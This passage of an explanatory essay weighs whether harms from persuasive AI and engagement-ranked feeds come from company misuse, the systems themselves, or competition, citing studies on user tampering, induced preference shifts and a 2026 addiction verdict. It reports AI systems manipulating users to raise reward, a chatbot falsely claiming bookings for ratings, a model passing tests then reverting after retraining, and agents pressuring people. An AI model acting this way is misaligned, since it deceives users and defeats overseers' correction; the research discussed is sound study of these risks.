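Chollet feared the concentration of power, which could increase if AI makes persuasion cheap. The power might go to whoever can afford the most persuasive models, or to the companies that supply those models and decide what they will argue for.

Low prices can reduce a richer campaign's advantage. Suppose one campaign has £1 million, another has £10,000, and a million voters are willing to talk. If canvassers cost £5 a conversation, the richer campaign can afford 200,000 conversations and the poorer one 2,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. If an AI costs 5p a conversation, the poorer campaign can reach 200,000 voters. The richer one could afford 20 million conversations, but only a million voters are willing to talk, so its lead falls to 5 to 1. At a penny a conversation, both campaigns could reach all million voters.

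The richer campaign could still buy a better model, but in the British experiments on political persuasion, larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A small open model could be made about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Money would probably matter more for getting voters to start a conversation. If both sides had similarly persuasive models, some of their efforts would cancel out.

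Companies that supply chatbots have advantages that a campaign can't easily buy. Their users already talk to the chatbot every day, and a company may hold records of millions of conversations, which it could use to learn what changes minds. It can also have the chatbot help one candidate and refuse to argue for another, or slightly favor one side in every answer, and users might not notice. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants said that the extension had made no difference to their experience on X. That experiment changed a feed, not a chatbot's answers, and nobody has shown that a chatbot company has done anything similar. But a company could change its own chatbot without asking users to install anything.

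Open models limit a supplier's power, because a campaign or swindler that the supplier turns away can download one and run it. Society depends on companies' restraint if only a few of them offer highly persuasive models, but once anyone can run such a model, a company's refusal protects nobody and malicious use becomes the larger worry.

Better objectives don't get rid of concentrated power either. Somebody still has to decide whether a feed should reduce polarisation and which posts count as outrage. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing rankings to shift people's attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. Chollet proposes letting users steer their own recommendations, which would spread the power more widely. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' own wishes comes closest to this, but the attacks on opponents remained.

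### Means that nobody foresaw

Operators may choose an objective without foreseeing how the system will pursue it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example from a study of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. Posts from the accounts users followed tended to express the users' own values (average correlation 0.30), but among these posts, X's ranking tended to promote those that went against users' values (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

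Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue, and X has weighted replies heavily. Someone who argues with a post may therefore receive more posts like it, and arguing with those may bring still more. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally, and it relies on records of likes, reposts and replies from only 149 participants. If it is right, people at X chose the weight, as someone did in the example of the two posts, but nobody decided to fill users' feeds with posts they object to.

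That would excuse X's engineers only for a while. A drug company can withdraw a pill once it has evidence that the pill damages the liver, even if it doesn't know how. Similarly, a manager who learns that a feed is harming people can change the weights without understanding what the model has learned.

The broad effects of engagement ranking were also fairly easy to predict. Before collecting any data, Milli and colleagues registered five main predictions about Twitter's feed. Four were right, including that it would show more hostility and make people feel worse about the other side. The failed prediction, which was the most charitable to Twitter, was that the feed would leave people less angry, sad and anxious. The researchers had assumed that platforms test for whatever brings users back.

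Some harms are much harder to find. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage 2% of its users to do dangerous things looked normal on standard tests, so an operator who ran those tests carefully would have seen nothing wrong. Until someone devised a better test, the operator could not in practice observe the harm, and even a charge of negligence might fail.

Another difficulty is that people chose the machine's objective in almost every accident involving one. Vallor says that today's AI is as mindless as a toaster. A toaster's makers chose its purpose, sold it and made a profit. If an undetectable fault in the wiring burns down a kitchen, nobody calls the fire misuse, although the toaster had no interest in starting it. The first two premises are true of the toaster, so they can't show that a harm is misuse. The fire would be the makers' doing if they had received reports of earlier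 fires and kept selling the toaster. The misuse argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence about what particular people knew and could have changed.

The argument also doesn't cover a system that no longer follows anyone's instructions. Suppose someone sets a persuasive chatbot running on rented computers, where it earns enough to pay its own bills, and then loses the means to shut it down. That person is to blame for releasing it but can no longer change its objective. Or suppose a company tries to retrain a model, which behaves well in tests and then returns to its old behavior. The company might have been careless in building it, but the model would be pursuing an objective that the company had tried to remove. Vallor could still be right that the model wants nothing, because a system can pursue an objective without feeling anything about it.

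## How good is the argument that the machine itself is a source of harm?

People who blame the machine may be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that a system can find harmful means that nobody chose while pursuing the objective it was given. The strong claim is that a system can seek influence over people for goals of its own. The chatbot that learned to tell customers falsely that it had booked their tickets, because they then rated it higher, supports the weak claim. It would support the strong claim if it kept deceiving people when deception was no longer rewarded, for example to stop the company from replacing it.

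### A more predictable user

The best-known version of the weak claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a feed built to maximise clicks does best by making people more predictable, not by showing them what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the user zdgroff quotes the passage and asks what supports it.

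A system could get more clicks by making a viewer more predictable. Suppose she wants football on half her evenings and cooking on the other half, and the system can't tell which kind of evening it is. If she clicks on 60% of the items that suit her mood and 10% of the others, the system gets clicks on 35% of items whatever it shows. If it could make her want football every evening, it would get clicks on 60%, even if she liked football no more than before.

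According to the New Statesman, Russell said in his BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". He was more cautious in a World Economic Forum podcast recorded soon afterwards, saying that nobody outside the companies really knows how AI drives polarisation, because the companies keep the data to themselves. He called the available analysis suggestive but not conclusive. He said that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built", and that the companies had probably not intended this. His evidence in the podcast is therefore mainly an argument about how changing people would improve such a system's results.

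### Seven items

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of neutral items and 30% of inflammatory ones. Once she has seen five inflammatory items, she clicks on 70% of them. Over n items, where n is at least five, the expected clicks are

neutral items only = 0.4n

inflammatory items only = (5 × 0.3) + 0.7(n − 5) = 0.7n − 2

A system that maximises only the chance of the next click always shows her neutral items, because she is 40% likely to click on those and 30% likely to click on inflammatory ones. Over 50 items, this brings 20 clicks, while the inflammatory course brings 33. A system that maximises clicks over all 50 will therefore change her if it learns that it can. The inflammatory course is behind after six items, by 2.2 clicks to 2.4, but ahead after seven, by 2.9 to 2.8.

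The change may still be worthwhile for a system that discounts future clicks. In an endless session, the inflammatory course scores higher whenever the discount factor is above about 0.76, and the music recommender described earlier used 0.9.

The system can also change the user without planning ahead or calculating the benefit of changing her. Suppose the one-step system shows her an inflammatory item one time in ten, at random, to keep learning about her tastes. After about 50 items, she will have seen five inflammatory ones. Once the system learns from a few more random items that she now clicks on 70% of the inflammatory ones, it will show her inflammatory items all the time.

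Real users might prefer inflammatory items from the start. One commenter under zdgroff's post thinks nothing favours Russell's account over this simpler one, in which the feed shows people extreme posts because they click on them, and the posts then make them more extreme. The harm could be the same in either case, but the remedy would differ, because shortening the system's planning horizon would stop only the changes that the system planned.

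The same commenter suggests that researchers could tell these explanations apart by offering a system a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that they are less likely to click on but that polarises those who do. In the example, a system that maximises the next click would choose a neutral item with a 40% chance of a click over an inflammatory one with a 30% chance. A system that keeps choosing the inflammatory item may be accepting fewer clicks now to get more later. It might also be showing unusual items to learn what the user likes, so the test needs a further comparison.

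### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) make that comparison in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it influences. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded response and then to the reward. Designers want the system to earn its reward this way. Another path runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to her later responses, and then to the reward. If the system can earn more reward through this second path, it has an incentive to change her opinions.

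A user's opinions need not appear in the system's data. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

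Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when the incentive for it exists. A system exploits that incentive only if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. A system that was only exploring, or giving people what they already wanted, would behave the same way in either case.

They then trained a system on five simulated users, who differed in how often they clicked on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. The strongly left-wing user at first clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The system used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term reward of each possible action, and made 30 recommendations per session.

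The system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the session, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles and got extra clicks as a result. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist mostly centrist articles.

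The system learned this sequence without being given it, but the researchers had made it possible by programming the simulated users to click more on their own side's articles after seeing articles from the other side. They based this rule on earlier studies of social media users, and acknowledged that it was a great simplification. In the experiment that cut like-minded posts on Facebook, seeing more from the other side did not measurably polarise users, which gives some reason to doubt that the rule holds generally.

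Even in this simulated world, tampering earned rewards similar to those of a crude strategy that recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The system still ended up tampering each time the researchers retrained it. An operator could have given up tampering while losing little reward, but one who looked only at the rewards would have had no reason to suspect it was happening.

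Someone could also use this mechanism deliberately. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, designed rewards to encourage simulated recommenders to manipulate users' political beliefs. He does not claim that anyone is doing this now. If someone did, the harm would be human misuse, because a person would have made changing users the goal. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, the system was rewarded for clicks and polarised users to get them.

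### When a short horizon isn't enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how a seemingly obvious remedy, making a system look only one step ahead, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data, for instance by changing its users. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

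One of their tests is a game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more on the present move than cooperating, but lowers the score on the next move by a full point. A system trained to maximize only its score on the present move should always defect, and with the standard training method it almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a second layer of training that developers use to tune their models. It trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that was cooperating had probably also cooperated on the previous move, which raised its current score, so the outer loop multiplied cooperative copies. In large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, even though the inner training still rewarded only the present move.

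Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, in which showing people an article increased their interest in its subject. The outer loop made the recommender better at predicting users' clicks, and it also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers stress that they had built such changes into the simulation, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased them. When they compared systems of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, perhaps because weaker systems could not exploit the opportunity to change users' interests.

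This result is a good reply to the objection that a machine only does what people tell it, because the objective was accurate prediction both with and without the outer loop. An engineer might add such a loop to speed up training without realising that it would also change how the system treats people.

When a company compares versions of its feed and keeps the one that brings the most people back, it is running a similar outer loop by hand, and it may end up keeping the version that changed its users most.

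A recommender can also improve its score by changing who its users are. Suppose half of a service's 100 users click on 60% of what they see and the other half click on 30%, for an average of 45%. If the second half leave, the average rises to 60%, even though the remaining users click no more often than before. A company that judged its feed by click rate would see an improvement. But total clicks would have fallen by a third, and a company that sells advertisements would have a strong reason to notice that.

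Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among separate groups of simulated users, so that no copy stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the game but not in the news service.

### Which changes are safe?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, propose predicting how a feed would change people before anyone uses it, and penalising it for unwanted changes. They tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. A far-sighted system drove users strongly towards one such set of tastes, while a short-sighted system had a similar but much weaker effect.

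Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts", changes in users' tastes that they are willing to trust, rather than trying to define a good change. They then measure how far a feed departs from these shifts. One safe shift is no change. Another is whatever change would have happened if the user had received random recommendations, their rough substitute for having no recommender. A system penalised for departing from the safe shifts is rewarded for choosing items that users value now, and also items that they would have valued with their original tastes or with the tastes they would have developed on a random feed.

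| System | Value to users with their present tastes | With their original tastes | With tastes from a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows what an engagement measure would record, and the far-sighted system scored highest of the three. Its users valued what it gave them, but they would have got nothing from it with their original tastes. The penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would need a strong reason to accept it.

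These results assume that the system had an exact model of how its users' tastes changed. When it had to learn this model from 7,500 earlier simulated sessions, the penalty still greatly improved the two measures based on safe shifts.

Some changes that the penalty discourages may be welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that one of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. That person would benefit from a feed whose good recipes gradually changed their taste, but the feed could still be penalised because random recommendations might never have done so. Ashton and Franklin argue that the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to find out what people want to want.

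A random feed isn't neutral either, because it reflects whatever people have uploaded. If most of a platform's posts are abuse or AI-generated junk, the "natural" change is what comes from seeing mostly abuse or junk. Carroll and colleagues accept that random recommendations are only an approximation, and that any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict its effect on someone could ask permission first, as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that a system might then try to change what people want to want. A person's answer could also depend on when the system asks. A girl who agrees at midnight to become keener on late-night videos might refuse the next morning.

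Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer giving it no incentive, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments. Penalizing a feed whenever a user departs from her original tastes gives it an incentive to keep her as she is, which would discourage it from showing her an argument that might rightly persuade her.

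### Feeds with real users

All of these experiments used simulations. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". A year earlier, a project that included Russell had reviewed research on real platforms for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. Its report, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), found that some outside studies reported significant harm, some small effects and others none. They argued that no method available to outsiders could properly test what a recommender causes. That would require giving different versions of a feed to different groups of users, as the companies themselves do.

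Outside researchers have since found ways to run such experiments. In one, switching to X's ranked feed made people more conservative on several issues, which is good evidence that a live feed can change its users. They also changed whom they followed. This looks like an induced preference shift, in which what the system shows users changes what they want.

However, the experiment doesn't show user tampering. That would require evidence that X's system promoted activists because people who follow activists engage more later on. It may have promoted posts that people were likely to reply to that day. Russell's argument is also about people becoming more predictable, not more conservative. zdgroff proposed testing predictability by giving one group a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment and comparing how predictable they are. He suspected there would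 be no difference.

Many deployed feeds are optimized over short periods, and YouTube's reinforcement learning counted rewards only over hours. Five items were enough to change the user in the example, but if changing someone's politics takes months, a system optimized for a single evening can't take the eventual benefit into account. If the company compares versions of its feed over several months, though, it could still favor those that cause the change.

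zdgroff also doubts that today's systems could detect the benefit of changing people, because it would be lost in random variation and outweighed by the gains from showing people what they already like. Suppose that seeing five inflammatory items raises the user's click rate to only 45%, instead of 70%. The change then breaks even at 15 items, and over 50 it brings 21.75 clicks instead of 20. A platform that tried each course on a hundred such users would usually notice the difference. The difficulty is knowing which course to try. With a thousand kinds of item, there are a million billion possible sequences of five, and most of them may do nothing useful.

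A more capable system might need less trial and error. In the podcast, Russell says that existing algorithms represent each person only as a history of clicks, and that future ones that understood human psychology could be much more effective. He concludes that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". This is plausible if the objective stays the same, and language models already respond to what people reveal about themselves. In a simulation, the therapy chatbot did not need months of clicks to single out the few users who rewarded bad advice.

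Even if researchers proved that a real feed tampers with its users, that would not show that feeds are the main cause of America's partisan divisions, which are older than Facebook. Commenters under zdgroff's post mention people whose politics changed after they began watching cable news, which sends every viewer the same programmes. These are anecdotes, but they describe a way for media to change people without a learning system. Russell's suggestion that click-maximising algorithms might contribute to the end of NATO goes far beyond what the simulations or the experiment on X can support.

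### Goals of its own

Russell's account of feeds does not support the strong claim. He says the algorithm does not know people exist and has no explicit objective to radicalise them. The simulated systems changed users because doing so increased the systems' reward. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had stopped rewarding the extra clicks that came from polarisation and continued the training, the system would no longer have been rewarded for polarising people.

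To support the strong claim, we would need evidence that a system sought influence its training had never rewarded, or kept seeking it after its operators had tried to train it to stop. Influence over people is useful for so many purposes that a system might seek it whatever its task. If a system told to get a proposal approved put pressure on the reviewer, it would be using a method nobody chose to reach a goal that a person had set, so this would be an example of the weak claim.

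In 2026, some AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, put pressure on real people although nobody had told them to. These cases suggest that the weak claim can hold outside simulations, but they don't show that the agents had goals of their own, because the pressure could have served an assigned task or followed from instructions that outsiders couldn't see. Researchers could investigate by giving the same agent the same task, along with an easy way to complete it that didn't involve the person. If the agent took it and left the person alone, the pressure had probably been a means to the task. If the agent kept up the pressure, researchers would have to look for another explanation, such as hidden instructions, habits left over from training, or a goal that nobody had given it.

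## Could the source be competition and demand, with nobody directing the outcome?

A feed could keep people up at night even if its managers disliked the result and its software had no goals of its own. On this third account, the harm comes from competition and demand, and no operator wants it. Each company makes its app harder to put down because rivals would otherwise take its users, so none can prevent the harm alone. People keep using the apps because they like them or because everyone they know is there.

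### Two apps and four outcomes

Suppose that two video apps share a market. Each can choose a restrained design, which pauses after every few clips, or a compulsive one, which never pauses. Their profits depend on both choices:

| | App B is restrained | App B is compulsive |
|---|---|---|
| App A is restrained | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| App A is compulsive | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

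If B uses a restrained design, A earns 13 with a compulsive design and 10 with a restrained one. If B uses a compulsive design, A earns 7 with a compulsive design and 4 with a restrained one. A therefore earns 3 more with the compulsive design whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Without any malice or mistake, both choose the compulsive design and earn 7 each, when they would have earned 10 each if both had chosen restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

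Both owners would choose restraint instead if compulsive design brought each a fine of more than 3, or lost each that much because users left in disgust. A single owner of both apps would also choose restraint, since its total profit would be 20, compared with 17 with one compulsive app and 14 with two.

The companies might also restrain themselves if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each promises to stay restrained until the other breaks the promise, and then to make its own app compulsive for good. Breaking the promise earns a company an extra 3 this quarter but costs it 3 in every later quarter. If a company values each quarter's profit at a fraction δ of the previous quarter's, keeping the promise pays when δ is at least 0.5. If a rival takes two quarters to notice the change, δ has to be at least 0.71. Companies can easily see that a rival's app has stopped pausing but can't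 see a change in its secret ranking weights, so promises about ranking are harder to keep.

This argument assumes that two compulsive apps earn less than two restrained ones. That is plausible if the apps mostly take time from each other, because both companies pay for extra engineering and end up with the same share of the audience. But if users sleep less to spend more time on the apps, both might earn 11 instead of 7. The companies would then be better off, and the claim that no operator wanted the result would no longer hold.

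When researchers paid people to leave Facebook, they spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, so apps compete for many of the same minutes. But in the screen-time experiment, self-control problems increased people's total use of the tempting apps, which suggests that compulsion increases the hours people spend on the industry's products as a whole. The industry's revenue might not grow as much, since more time on apps doesn't by itself increase advertisers' budgets.

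### When a rival makes an app less compulsive

Competition doesn't always make apps worse. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models companies that choose how addictive to make a free service. People gain less from joining a more addictive service, but once they have joined, each extra minute is more tempting.

Breaking up a large platform could help users or harm them, depending on how scarce their time is. If a viewer has only an hour to spare and one app already gets all of it, making the app more addictive gains the company nothing and may put her off joining. When there is a second app, each company can take viewing time from the other, so both make their apps more addictive. If she has plenty of time, the result can reverse. A single company can make its app more addictive until joining is barely worthwhile, but a rival gives her an alternative and forces both companies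 to treat her better.

The model also has a version of the two-app trap. When making a service more addictive costs money, companies can make their services more addictive than is good for their own profits, and they would all earn more if they cut back together. Ichihashi and Kim find that a legal cap on time can also help, by weakening the incentive to make services addictive. But they assume that people can see how addictive a service is before they join and can stay away as a precaution, and a fifteen-year-old choosing a video app may not know how addictive it is.

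### What a cleaner feed costs

A field experiment has measured roughly what an app would lose by being the only restrained one. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them. It hid a post or comment if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed 7% of what the group would have seen.

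Their time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and they saw 2.3 fewer advertisements a day there, a drop of 27%. On Twitter, the number of advertisements fell by 6%. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. This is what the two-app example predicts for a company that acts alone, but the effect was much smaller.

At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand advertisements, Facebook would have lost about one and a half cents per user per day, or roughly $560 million a year across 100 million users. This extrapolation is rough because the participants were heavy desktop users and most people use Facebook on their phones.

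A company may be able to reduce the cost by choosing a better ranking instead of just deleting posts. Stray and colleagues' less hostile rankings slightly increased time on X. Northwestern University (2026) reports that another feed, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and constant posters, reduced exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment. Enjoyment doesn't necessarily bring revenue, but these results suggest that what a company gains or loses in such a race depends partly on how it designs its feed.

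The extra engagement doesn't show that people wanted the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts later. People seemed to want more for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but swearing made no clear difference.

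Removing toxic posts can also make readers feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people through a similar six-week experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, while hiding a similar share of other posts at random had no such effect. Hiding toxic posts also made people lonelier, perhaps because many of those posts came from friends or from their own political side. A company that leaves such posts up might therefore help some readers, even if the people the posts attack are worse off.

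### Who pays for the feed

How a company charges can change what it gains from holding attention. Suppose an app gives a user an hour of entertainment a day, which is worth $2 a month to her. Filling the app with quarrels would keep her there for an hour and a half a day but reduce its value to her to $1 a month. A company that sells advertising would add the quarrels because, at the earlier rate of five cents an hour, they would raise its monthly revenue from $1.50 to $2.25. A company that sells subscriptions would leave them out, since they would lower the most it could charge her from $2 a month to $1.

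Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) reach this result more generally in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*. Content that harms users can be profitable for a service funded by advertising if it makes them stay longer. The incentive disappears under subscription as long as the service's value to each user doesn't depend on how many others use it, though on social media it usually does.

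Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, also find that advertising leaves users worse off than subscription does, but for a different reason. Some users in their model trust targeted advertisements too much and buy things that don't suit them. The extra demand raises prices for everyone, including users who aren't misled by the advertisements. Competition between platforms doesn't solve this, because the trusting users overvalue the advertisements and put up with more of them. The model holds constant the time people spend on the platform, so it explains overspending better than it explains lost sleep.

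The strongest evidence in favour of advertising comes from *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users. Hiding 82% of the advertisements increased users' time on Facebook by only 6% and did not make them value the service detectably more. In simulations based on these results, advertising was about as profitable as subscription and left users better off, because a fee drives people away much more than advertisements do.

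These simulations hold the quality of the feed constant, whereas the case against advertising is that it gives a company a reason to make the feed worse. They could both be right, because seeing an advertisement does a user little harm, but what the company does to show her more of them may harm her much more.

Charging users doesn't fully solve the problem either. A companion app that sells extra messages earns more when conversations run longer, and a company with monthly subscribers risks losing those who rarely open the app.

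### Students who wish TikTok would disappear

Users can be caught in a dilemma too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students in 2023 how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer generated an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was at least the lowest amount they had accepted. Overstating that amount could therefore lose them a deal they wanted.

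The researchers then described a plan for all participants at the student's university to leave together if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students there.

| What active users were asked about | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Leaving after the others had been asked to leave | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Having everyone leave, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

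The last row gives averages. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave, so many students were using an app they wished nobody used.

The reason is that other people's use makes staying away worse. In the researchers' framework, the payment a student would need to quit an app alone equals the value of using it minus the value of not using it, when others still do. For TikTok, that payment averages $55. The average user is $24 worse off than in a world without TikTok, so quitting alone would leave them about $79 worse off (24 + 55). Using it is therefore the sensible choice, even for someone with perfect self-control.

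Students who wanted the app gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues. A general dislike of technology doesn't seem to explain the result, since students still valued map apps when asked the same questions.

The dollar figures are less certain than the pattern. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have liked the apps more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without it. The Instagram participants also put the chance of the collective experiment going ahead at only about 45%, so some may not have answered very seriously. Bursztyn and colleagues found, though, that students who thought the experiment more likely to go ahead were keener for everyone to leave.

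### What if people want it?

The simplest demand-side argument is that companies make moreish apps because people like them. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed that even an addictive habit could be part of a sensible plan. In their theory, past use builds up a stock that gradually fades:

tomorrow's stock = (the part of today's stock that has not faded) + today's use

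A product is addictive if having used more of it in the past makes someone want to use more of it now. A rational addict knows this, and before starting weighs the pleasure against all the later effects, including the difficulty of stopping. Someone who expects a series to take over her evenings for a month may still be right to start it, and anyone who stopped her would be replacing her judgement with their own.

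The theory can be tested, because a rational addict responds to future prices. If she knows that using an app will cost more next month, she should cut down now to weaken the habit. In the screen-time experiment, people who knew that a bonus for lower use was coming hardly cut down beforehand.

Later economists, including Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi in 2001, kept the idea of a forward-looking addict but allowed people to break their own plans. Suppose another hour of videos will give a girl 5 units of pleasure tonight and leave her 8 units worse off tomorrow. In the morning, both effects are in the future, so she compares 5 with 8 and plans to go to bed. At eleven o'clock that night, she gives tomorrow's harm only half as much weight, compares 5 with 4, and keeps watching.

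Unlike a rational addict, this girl would have a use for a limit on her own behaviour, as would most participants in the screen-time experiment. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, say the evidence suggests that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems. Becker and Murphy's theory might describe the other 40% or more fairly well.

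AI companions strengthen the demand-side argument because they can respond to what each person wants. Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, argue that people worry too much about AI subverting us and too little about it seducing us. They analysed a million ChatGPT conversations and found that the second most popular use was sexual role-play, which users wanted without anyone having to trick them.

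But Pataranutaporn and Mahari doubt that people can meaningfully consent to such relationships, because the companion is charming and "for many the alternative is nothing at all". Existing demand also explains why people download these apps better than it explains everything the apps do afterwards. A lonely man may genuinely want a companion, and may be better off with one than with silence, without wanting it to make him feel guilty when he says goodnight.

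### Will assistants go the same way?

AI chats have begun to carry advertising, which fits a pattern described in *Advertising Is an Emergent Property*, a post from the newsletter Platform Papers. Successful platforms have repeatedly avoided advertising at first, for fear of spoiling their product or reputation, then adopted it once they matured.

However, an advertisement beside an answer doesn't necessarily change the answer. The larger risk is that a company paid per advertisement starts rewarding its model for longer conversations. Researchers could test for this by sending the same questions to the free and paid versions of an assistant, before and after the company introduces advertising, and comparing how often each version flatters the user or ends with another question. Without such a comparison, the spread of advertising is evidence that the incentive exists, but not that it has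 changed how assistants behave.

Competition has already changed which AI products companies build, though not always towards compulsive ones. It reportedly helped move OpenAI from Sora to coding and business tools, and an employer who pays for a coding assistant wants the job finished rather than a long chat. But when El and Zou's models competed for an audience's approval, they learned to make more false or misleading claims in most of the tests.

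### Does a race excuse the companies in it?

In the two-app example, a company that restrains itself alone earns 4, which is 3 less than it could have earned but still a profit. If it says "we had no choice", it means that restraint was less profitable. The excuse would be much stronger if restraint meant a loss of 2 and eventual bankruptcy. A large platform and a struggling start-up could therefore face the same competition and deserve different amounts of blame.

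Companies have sometimes accepted a disadvantage despite competition, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update while rivals were seeking the same users. Facebook, by contrast, would not extend a change that had reduced false content if doing so lowered engagement too much. Competition may have motivated that refusal, but Facebook's managers still made the decision.

Companies also help create the pressure on their users. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand for its product by making life worse for people who don't have it. Their example is the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone. Apple may sell more iPhones because the bubbles embarrass people who don't own one. Someone at Apple chose the colour, even if nobody there intended it to lead to teasing.

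Lobbying is another way to test the excuse that a company wants a different outcome but can't reach it alone. If competition holds two companies at 7 when both would prefer 10, both should welcome a law that restrains them equally. A company may have good reasons to lobby against such a law, such as believing that foreign rivals would ignore it or that officials would define "compulsive" badly. But it may also be earning more from compulsive design than it would if everyone stopped, in which case the excuse is no longer true.

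## Whom have courts, lawmakers and developers held responsible?

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call KGM. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she told the jury that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

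The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the danger and caused the plaintiff substantial harm, Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

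Negligence alone would not amount to human misuse, but this jury also found that the companies knew of the danger, in effect accusing them of continuing despite the harm.

### What the executives knew

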